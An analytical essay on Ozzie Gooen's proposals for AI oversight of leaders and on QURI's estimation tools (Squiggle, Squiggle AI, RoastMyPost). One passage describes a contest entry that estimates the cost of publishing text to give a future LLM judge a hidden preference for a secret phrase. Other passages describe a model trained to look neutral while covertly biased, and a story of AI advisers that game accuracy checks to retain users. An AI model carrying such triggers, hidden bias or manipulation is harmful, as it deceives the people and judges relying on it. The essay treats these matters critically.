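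Gooen's proposal for overseeing leaders came first, in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* (2024). He argued that a small number of people in government and business have most of the influence, so improving their conduct is worth more than improving everyone's reasoning a little. He cited the board crises at FTX and OpenAI as signs that institutions oversee their leaders badly. He saw no way to improve governments or companies very much in the next 20 years without AI.

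Gooen's alternative is AI-assisted governance, his term for using AI to advise, check and oversee the people who run organizations. AI systems could help leaders plan and negotiate, write secure software for management decisions, and look for signs of corruption in leaders' communications. Few leaders would let another person watch them 24 hours a day, but they might be more willing to accept an AI monitor if it kept nearly everything private and outsiders could watch the monitor itself as closely as they liked.

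Gooen hoped this would allow "superhuman" standards, such as 99.99% reliability in not taking bribes or deceiving people. He doubted that human oversight alone could get a team of 20 people to that level. How strict this standard is depends on whether the rate applies to each person per year or to each decision. If each person has a 0.01% chance of taking a bribe in a year, a team of 20 will have about one case every 500 years. If the 0.01% applies to each decision and everyone makes 1,000 decisions a year, the team will have about two cases a year.

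Proving such a figure is also hard. To be 95% confident that an AI monitor misses fewer than one bribe in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 cases without a miss. They could invent that many, but real officials may hide bribes in ways the testers never thought of, and nobody can count the bribes that went undetected.

Human and AI auditors can catch more together than either can alone. If each misses one bribe in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. Gooen expected that few tricks would fool both. He also suggested requiring approval from both a person and an AI system for sensitive actions.

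He saw AI companies as the natural place to start, since they badly need oversight and are good at building AI tools. In his plan, a government sets demanding standards for how an AI company must be run before it may develop more powerful systems. The company builds better oversight tools to meet them. Regulators and auditors adopt some of these tools, use them to examine the company, and then revise the standards, relaxing some if that looks very safe. The company then develops AI up to the new limit, and the cycle repeats.

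The first standards could be impossible to meet at the time, provided future AI offered a way to meet them. One weakness is that companies would build the tools used to inspect them, so Gooen wanted independent auditors to try to break the tools. The plan also depends on a government willing to block a company's next product until its management improves. Gooen called the regulatory route "perhaps very unlikely".

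### Letting an AI read the files

An overseer needs to see private messages and accounts, which leaders have good and bad reasons to keep secret. In *LLM-Secured Systems*, Gooen (2024) proposes giving these records to an LLM that answers questions about them but reveals only what its instructions allow.

He compares it to a cloud storage service that assigns each customer a private lawyer. If a cousin asks for photos, the lawyer picks out the ones the customer is happy to share. If a court needs to know whether the customer was in Hawaii on a certain day, the lawyer finds the least evidence that will settle the question. An LLM would be much cheaper and faster than a lawyer. Its owner could log everything it did and erase its memory afterward.

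Suppose an anti-corruption agency wants to check a minister who awards building contracts. The minister's emails and bank records go into a secure store that only an LLM can read. The agency asks whether any bidder has paid the minister or the minister's family. If the LLM finds nothing, it tells the agency only that. If it finds a suspicious payment, it releases the relevant records and keeps unrelated ones, such as medical bills, private. The agency could have an LLM-secured system of its own, so that the minister's system could check why the agency wanted the information.

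Older techniques offer stronger guarantees for narrower tasks. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer do calculations on data it can't read, but it is poorly suited to judging whether an email hints at a bribe. Gooen accepted weaker guarantees in exchange for the flexibility of LLMs. He said the LLMs of mid-2024 were too unreliable for most sensitive data, and suggested simple limits in the meantime. A fixed rule could cap the output at 20 lines per person per day, or the LLM could be added to an existing permission system and allowed to refuse access but not grant it.

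Even a perfect LLM can't find a bribe that isn't recorded in the files it reviews. A minister might have a second email account or discuss the payment on a walk. Gooen acknowledged that ruling this out could mean monitoring everything a person does, which he thought would make sense only in exceptional cases.

He also warned that a company could use these systems to stop employees from leaking evidence of wrongdoing, and he guessed that they would make whistleblowing harder overall. Companies could leave illegal choices, such as price fixing, to automated processes and then deny responsibility. He expected parties in a democracy to want their own politicians monitored, because a corrupt senator hurts the whole party. An autocrat, however, could monitor everyone else and refuse to be monitored. So the technology would probably strengthen accountability where some already exists and weaken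 it where there is little.

### Bias, white lies and reluctant officials

One commenter on *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* called the plan a gift to the corrupt. The commenter argued that somebody could train a model to look neutral while slightly favoring one side, and inspectors would not find the bias in the model's billions of numbers. Accidental bias would be just as hard to see. The commenter added that human decisions are spread over many people, so one person's flaws do less damage.

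Gooen replied that people are often black boxes too, and that he wanted AI to assist them, not replace them. He would trust a decision more if both recommended it than if only one did. He added that LLMs could write ordinary, checkable code for key tasks, so that officials would rely on the code instead of the model. This works well for something like a funding formula, which inspectors can read line by line, but it doesn't help with deciding whether a gift was a bribe. For that kind of judgment, the safest use is to have the AI flag cases for a person to investigate, though a biased model could still do harm by never flagging its maker's friends.

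Another commenter, Rocket, argued that politicians need to get away with small deceptions to broker compromises. A naive AI monitor might expose a harmless lie and wreck an international agreement. Human supervisors could correct the monitor, but if the lie rested on classified information, the monitor would have to reveal that information to them. Rocket also expected the public to demand stricter and stricter rules, because no politician wants to be seen defending lies.

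Gooen answered that organizations could introduce the systems gradually and choose where to use them. He also hoped for much less lying, because many routine lies in business do real harm. His answer addresses the concern about a naive monitor, but not the concern about public pressure. A government that starts by checking for bribery may find it hard to explain why it won't check speeches too.

If an AI checks speeches for lies, someone has to decide what counts as a lie. When someone in the same discussion welcomed a Welsh government commitment to outlaw lying in politics, another commenter predicted that the state would use the law against its opponents. That commenter also thought the example given of a "direct lie", a politician's claim about welfare for illegal immigrants, was misleading but partly true. An AI judge would have to settle the same kind of dispute, and whoever wrote its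 instructions would have a lot of power over the result.

EffectiveAdvocate worried that rulers might no longer need bureaucrats' consent if AI did their work. Policymakers currently need thousands of bureaucrats to carry out their plans and supply them with information, which probably stops some horrible ideas. Gooen was skeptical because he thought small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones and startups tend to get worse as they grow. EffectiveAdvocate replied that obeying the leader differs from making good decisions. Gooen agreed, and said that he wanted to add AI to existing institutions and could even imagine more people working in government.

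The commenter has the better argument here. A startup's slowness shows that a large staff can be inefficient, but the commenter's worry is about losing staff who would refuse to carry out a terrible order. Gooen would prefer to keep the officials, but that won't stop a ruler who has bought the software and wants to do without them.

### Why leaders might not want it

Tom Barnes doubted that technology was the main obstacle. Organizations could already put probabilities on easy and useful statements, but their leaders rarely do. Barnes blamed politics and bureaucracy, and thought reformers would first have to make an organization care about good governance, from inside or through outside pressure.

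Gooen agreed about outside pressure. He also suggested that the best-run companies may ignore probabilities because they aren't that useful at the top, and said he would expect businesses to adopt AI advice that clearly made them money. Jonas, who was working on a similar system, had tried to sell it to executives as a way to "align" the managers below them, but found little interest. Jonas's startup turned to AI agents instead, and a nonprofit that Jonas was helping worked on a free version. This is only one case, but it supports Barnes's view.

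By February 2025 Gooen was making much the same argument as Barnes. He wrote that few people care about high-quality intellectual work and that the most popular intellectuals are better at marketing than at research. He expected that many people would take a while to notice if forecasts became 50% more accurate, and he thought a company that improved its big-picture strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. He also thought that when leaders make major decisions badly, the cause is more often a conflict of interest or stubbornness than a lack of intelligence, and that somebody is often already recommending the right choice.

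If Gooen is right about this, another AI adviser won't help much, however clever it is. An AI overseer would help more because it could expose the conflict of interest. But the leaders with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse one, so the strongest version of his plan needs a law, a regulator or a determined board to impose it. That would still be true with better models, although they would make oversight easier to impose.

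### Rival AI systems that keep their users

In March 2025, Gooen published *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, speculative fiction about how the demand for accuracy could fail completely. In the story, set in 2028, people choose AI reasoners that suit their politics. Trump's supporters use DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and consulting firms sell managers confident-sounding systems with fancy graphics. The most accurate system, DR-BAYSIAN, is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Its users are mostly hedge funds and a few academics.

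People start giving their AI systems money to bet against one another. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first. Then the others learn to agree with it about precise, short-term facts, while developing worldviews that nobody can test or in which the bets don't matter. They also get better at keeping their users and compete hard for people who haven't yet chosen a side. Most people end up in epistemic lock-in, relying so fully on one source of reasoning that evidence no longer changes their views. This happens even though the story's premise is that humanity broadly succeeds in aligning AI.

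The story isn't evidence that lock-in will happen, and Gooen leaves open how much of an advantage honest systems will have in persuading people. But the story conflicts with his hope that people will come to trust AI advisers roughly as much as the advisers deserve, because DR-BAYSIAN has the best record but few users. Forecasting scores can't settle the argument, since every system does well on the questions that anyone can score. An AI overseer would also face distrust, and half the country might reject its verdict on a minister before reading it.

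Lock-in would also leave less time for people to learn when to trust AI advisers. Gooen wanted them to learn this gradually, which he guessed might take about three years. If lock-in could arrive around the same time as very powerful AI, he thought it might be worth investing heavily to improve epistemics quickly. Some of his precautions against dangerous AI strategists would work against this. He suggested that developers might not need to publicize their work much outside his own community, and could build tools that suit people the community trusts but put off most others. DR-BAYSIAN, which loses in his story, is a tool of this kind.

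## Squiggle and the AI tools QURI built

QURI's software was much more modest than the AI advisers and overseers Gooen imagined. Most of it helped people make numerical estimates. Starting in 2025, QURI also released tools that used LLMs to write the estimates or to check other people's blog posts.

### Calculating with ranges

Squiggle is a small programming language that QURI was developing by late 2021. It does the same job as Guesstimate, Gooen's spreadsheet for uncertain ranges. Values in Squiggle can be probability distributions as well as ordinary numbers, so a program can multiply two uncertain quantities just as it multiplies two numbers.

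Suppose a health charity expects to help 100 to 1,000 people and to give each of them 1 to 10 extra days of good health. In Squiggle, the total is:

```
people = 100 to 1000
daysEach = 1 to 10
people * daysEach
```

In Squiggle, "to" creates a lognormal distribution with 5% of its probability below the first number and 5% above the second, according to *Dist*, the documentation page on distributions. Someone who writes an estimate this way is 90% confident that the true value is between the two numbers. A lognormal distribution has a long tail of high values and never goes below zero. Its median is the square root of the two endpoints multiplied together, which is about 316 for people and 3.16 for days.

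The total has a median of 316 × 3.16 = 1,000 days. Its range is easier to find using logarithms, because the logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve. On the log scale, each input has a standard deviation of ln(10) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.70. If the inputs are independent, their product has a standard deviation of √(0.70² + 0.70²) ≈ 0.99 on the same scale, which gives a 90% range of about 196 to 5,100 days. The mean is 1,000 × e^(0.99²/2), or about 1,630 days, because the long tail raises it above the median.

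Multiplying the endpoints would give 100 to 10,000 days, which is too wide. That range covers about 98% of the possible outcomes, because there is a 5% chance that the charity helps fewer than 100 people and a 5% chance that each gains less than a day, but only a 0.25% chance of both. This assumes that the inputs are unrelated. If a good manager would both reach more people and help each of them more, the true range is wider than Squiggle's answer.

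Squiggle is mainly for combining judgments that people have already made. Its "to" shorthand accepts only positive numbers, so estimating the value of a project that might do harm requires a different distribution. *Squiggle Early Access* also rules out using the language for substantial data analysis or for Bayesian inference, which uses data to work out the most plausible values of an unknown quantity.

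People can write and share their models on Squiggle Hub, a free website. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* compares it to a more powerful but less visual Guesstimate. Being less visual is a drawback, since many people who can fill in a spreadsheet have never written a program.

### Having an LLM write the model

QURI found that even highly skilled experts often struggled with basic programming and made errors in their models. In January 2025 it released Squiggle AI, which writes the program for them. QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI* explains how the tool does this.

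A user types a question, such as whether a new bubble tea shop in Berkeley would be a good investment. The software sends it to an LLM, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with a long guide to Squiggle, and the LLM writes a first version of the model. If the program doesn't run, the software sends it back for repairs until it does. The LLM can then check the results, change any that look suspicious, and add explanations. Users choose how many times to repeat these last steps. The process usually produces 100 to 200 lines of editable code within three minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.35.

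Gooen said that building a model now took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of 2 to 3 hours. He was both the developer and the main user, so a newcomer's experience could be quite different.

One of QURI's examples compared donating $1 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation with spending it on restoring Notre-Dame cathedral. The model estimated 8 million extra years of healthy life from the first and 9,000 from the second. Even if the model is wrong by a factor of 50, the malaria donation would still add more healthy years. Another model estimated that a ten-person nonprofit would get back about ten times what it paid for Slack's chat software, assuming that searchable messages would save each person 1 to 4 hours a month. If each person saved only ten minutes a month, the subscription would probably lose money.

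Gooen was surprised by how many things the LLM would estimate. Claude was sometimes very reluctant to say which of several decisions was best, but would rank them immediately if he asked it to estimate the impact of each. One model put the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, which Gooen called clearly overconfident. Such estimates are useful for awkward questions, but their apparent precision can hide how little information the LLM has.

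QURI warned that Squiggle AI's models were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that different runs often reached very different conclusions. The tool also couldn't search the web, so users had to supply any recent data. QURI recommended generating two to four models for each question and adjusting them heavily. This is good advice, but users still have to decide which model to believe, which is the hardest part.

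Gooen later moved Squiggle AI to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could write models of about 500 lines. Longer models can include more considerations, but he had already found it hard to make complex ones understandable, especially to people who don't program.

One commenter asked why QURI maintained its own language when Python tools could do the same work and probably handle more complicated models. Rethink Priorities' *Squigglepy* already offered many of Squiggle's features in Python. Gooen replied that promising new tools often fail, that Squiggle's interface suited this kind of estimation, and that most of Squiggle AI would work with another language. But using Squiggle added work because LLMs had little information about it, and much of the development effort went into listing their common mistakes and how to fix them.

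### What a good model should do

Gooen had tried to define what makes a model good a few months earlier, in October 2024. QURI's *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs* starts with four features: a good model is accurate, handles several variables at once, is easy to understand, and is easy to change.

He expected six benefits from these features. A model can cover many cases, supply parts for other models, and give results tailored to a particular person. Outsiders can audit it, and its authors may discover something unexpected while building it. A model can also protect privacy. For example, a minister could enter the monetary value they place on a human life without revealing it to the analyst who built the model.

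Gooen thought researchers could formally test accuracy, coverage and personalization on questions with known answers. LLMs might grade how easy a model is to audit, while several of the other qualities would depend more on feedback from users. As a baseline, he proposed simply asking an LLM for the answer. A formal model has to improve on that answer enough to justify the extra time and money it takes.

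The right comparison for Squiggle AI is a quick answer from an ordinary chatbot, but QURI hadn't set up formal evaluations when it released the tool, largely because they can be complex and expensive. Its best evidence was that people liked using Squiggle AI, though a chatbot might have served them just as well.

Gooen also suggested that a model's own output could be used to partly assess its accuracy. Suppose someone's intuitive estimate is 50, with a standard deviation of 30, and a model gives 46, with a standard deviation of 15. If the model handles uncertainty well, the narrower distribution suggests that it has improved the estimate. But Squiggle AI's models were often overconfident, so a narrow range could equally mean that the model had left something out.

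### A contest with an LLM as judge

In February 2025 QURI offered $300 for the best Fermi estimate, hoping to discover creative ways of using AI. Under the rules in QURI's *$300 Fermi Model Competition* (2025), people could submit up to three entries, each under 5,000 words, with or without AI help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each entry from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and QURI averaged the scores from three runs. Surprise counted for 40% of the score, and robustness, model quality, and relevance to effective altruists and rationalists counted for 20% each. QURI could deduct points from entries that tried to game the judge, though it never did.

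QURI first announced that kairos_ had won, just ahead of Shankar Sivarajan. According to the comments on LessWrong's copy of *$300 Fermi Model Competition*, a participant then found an error in the calculations while looking through the app that displayed the results. When QURI redid the calculations, the surprise score for dmartin89's entry rose a lot, and it won. Gooen personally paid kairos_ $100 as a second prize to make up for the confusion.

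*Evaluation Results* (2025) gives the corrected scores for all eight entries, including these four:

| Place | Entrant | Surprise | Relevance | Robustness | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dmartin89 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | kairos_ | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 3 | Shankar Sivarajan | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 7 | niplav | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 |

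The winning entry estimated that climate migration would produce nearly 300,000 extra patents over 30 years, worth about $148 billion. Claude criticized the assumption that 15% of migrants would move to centers of innovation, which could greatly change the result, but rated the model's robustness above average.

The top two were so close that chance could easily have decided the order. If Claude had rated the winner's surprise two points lower in one of the three runs, kairos_ would have won. The original mistake, though, was in QURI's calculations, not Claude's judgment, and a participant could catch it because QURI had published the detailed results.

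One reader objected to how heavily surprise was weighted, since an extreme result may just mean the model is bad. Gooen answered that a big model that only confirms what you already expected isn't very useful, and that a bad model would lose points on the other criteria. In the scores, niplav's entry matched kairos_ on robustness and quality but came seventh because it wasn't surprising. This weighting may be fine for a contest, but a funder often needs to know whether the obvious answer is correct.

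Another entry, about corrupting the judge, estimated that for $1,000 to $100,000, someone could publish enough text to give a future LLM a lasting preference for contest entries containing a secret phrase. A commenter suggested that a single web page might achieve this more cheaply if the LLM found it while searching. A fixed LLM judge of the kind Gooen proposed would need protection from both methods.

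### Checking blog posts

In December 2025, QURI released RoastMyPost, a website where LLMs check blog posts and research documents. *Announcing RoastMyPost* describes separate checkers for facts, spelling, logical fallacies, forecasts, arithmetic and links. A user submits a document, chooses checkers and gets comments beside the text a few minutes later.

Most of the checkers split a post into chunks and examine each one separately. The fact checker looks up claims with Perplexity, an AI search service, and judges whether they are true. The forecast checker turns an author's prediction into a precise question, makes its own forecast and flags large disagreements. QURI also tested AI agents that could choose their own steps, but found them much slower, more expensive and only marginally better.

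QURI gave no error rates but described the rate of false alarms as "significant". It recommended the tool to experienced LLM users who would review the results themselves. It considered the tool decent at polishing drafts but not reliable enough to decide what an organization should publish.

Readers liked the idea more than the results. One author found that most of the flags they opened were misunderstandings. RoastMyPost flagged a sentence in the introduction as unsupported, although most of the post argued for it. The tool also had trouble with philosophical posts. When one writer argued that a claim had no empirical support, a checker flagged that argument for lacking empirical support.

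The tool worked better for a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Announcing RoastMyPost*, finding two real problems in their post. But the fallacy checker repeatedly flagged leaps of logic in the introduction, apparently because it hadn't processed the second half, which contained the justifications.

The fact checker also made plain mistakes, such as claiming there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps. Gooen thought it had confused the number killed with the number alive at one time. In another case it stopped after a short search, and he said a correct answer would probably have taken several more searches and cost more.

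The author who had found so many misunderstandings accepted that most of the fact checks might be right, but said this isn't enough to make the tool helpful. Suppose a post makes 100 factual claims, of which 4 are false. A checker that catches 3 of the false claims and wrongly flags 5 of the true ones is right about 94 of the 100, but 5 of its 8 warnings are wrong. Whether it is worth using depends on how long the post's writer needs to dismiss the 5 wrong warnings and how much harm the 3 errors it caught would have done.

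### Asking the same question 400 ways

RoastMyPost relied mostly on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two days after releasing the tool, Gooen proposed a method in *Opinion Fuzzing* for finding out how much LLM judgments depend on the choice of model and the wording of the question. The method is to ask several models the same question in many ways, sometimes telling them to answer as a particular kind of person, and then compare the answers.

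Forecasting bots already used a simpler version. The winner of one Metaculus contest took three answers from GPT-4o and five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme, and averaged the rest. Gooen also wanted to know why the answers differed.

His example question is whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Twenty wordings of the question, five models and four personas, such as an energy analyst and a climate investor, make 400 combinations. At the prices he listed, 400 short answers would cost from $0.11 with DeepSeek V3.2 to $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5. An LLM could also examine the first 50 answers and choose what to test with the next 300.

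In Gooen's made-up results, the forecasts range from 35% to 85%, with a median of 62%. Asking whether the target is "achievable" raises them by about 12 percentage points. After adjusting for such biases, he arrives at 55–65%.

One word can change a forecast by 12 points, but the 400 answers don't show which wording gives the more accurate forecast, so they can't justify the adjustment by themselves. To find out, a researcher would need to try both wordings on many questions and wait for the outcomes. Gooen acknowledged that the models might all agree on a wrong answer, partly because they share training data, and that simulated experts may not disagree the way real ones do.

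He built a small test application that asks many LLMs how strongly they agree with a claim and how confident they are. One claim was that there is at least a 10% chance that The Economist's index will no longer count the US as a democracy by 2030. Showing the LLMs a particular article changed many of their answers, but critical comments on it had little effect. The test couldn't show whether the article had the better arguments or the LLMs were too easily swayed by it.

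### Who used the tools

In the months before Squiggle AI was announced, 30 people outside QURI ran it 168 times, which would have cost less than $60 in total at QURI's prices. About 20 people attended three workshops, and they strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing the code by hand. One commenter was using it for research on effective zakat, the charitable giving that Islam requires. Another used RoastMyPost when considering research for The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research papers. The EA Forum's guide to Squiggle links to a model that draws on cost-effectiveness analyses by the charity evaluator GiveWell, though this doesn't mean GiveWell used Squiggle.

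In the most detailed example, members of ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans for global catastrophes, used Squiggle AI to compare two ways of protecting essential workers in an extreme pandemic: stockpiling protective equipment, or planning how to quickly expand measures such as germicidal lighting once the pandemic began. Squiggle AI estimated that planning was 34 times as cost-effective, with a range from 8.5 to 140. When only charitable spending was counted, the estimate was 47 times, with a range from 23 to 100.

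The ALLFED members supplied no numbers but thought the ones Squiggle AI chose were reasonably sensible. Squiggle AI's range for the cost of a stockpile, $4 billion to $20 billion, just included an expert's figure of $20 billion. However, the final range of 23 to 100 is very narrow for a comparison of how well two programs would prevent the collapse of civilization. ALLFED's question was a good use of the tool, but the answer gives more reason to investigate planning than to believe that planning is 47 times better.

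### Why QURI stopped

In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen gave several reasons for ending new work in June 2026. He had recently felt constrained by QURI's computing budget and had become more concerned about short timelines, the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon. After long deliberation, he also decided that the job at Google DeepMind had a higher expected value than continuing QURI. He thought he was unlikely to return full-time.

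Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will keep running. QURI will pay for hosting, install security updates and review outside contributions when it can. It has no full-time employees left, but Gooen remains president of the board and a couple of contractors work part-time. QURI has enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance. It is closing Foretold and the forecast search engine Metaforecast, neither of which had worked for some time.

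One commenter offered to take over QURI and thought this would need about $1 million over two years. Gooen replied that there was little to take over apart from Guesstimate and Squiggle, and that a new organization might make just as much sense. He was unsure how easy it would be to raise the money. QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million, one year at a time, and had still found fundraising difficult. He thought money from Anthropic and similar sources might make it easier, but he hadn't seen this happen yet.

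Gooen was still enthusiastic about Guesstimate and Squiggle, and said that researchers he considered impactful still used them. But he wasn't sure that Squiggle offered enough to interest a large company, especially as LLMs became more powerful and changed which decision tools were worth having. An LLM that can write and run a good model in Python removes much of the need for a simpler language. People who want to read the model and change its assumptions may still prefer Squiggle, but they are a much smaller market than all the people who want an answer.
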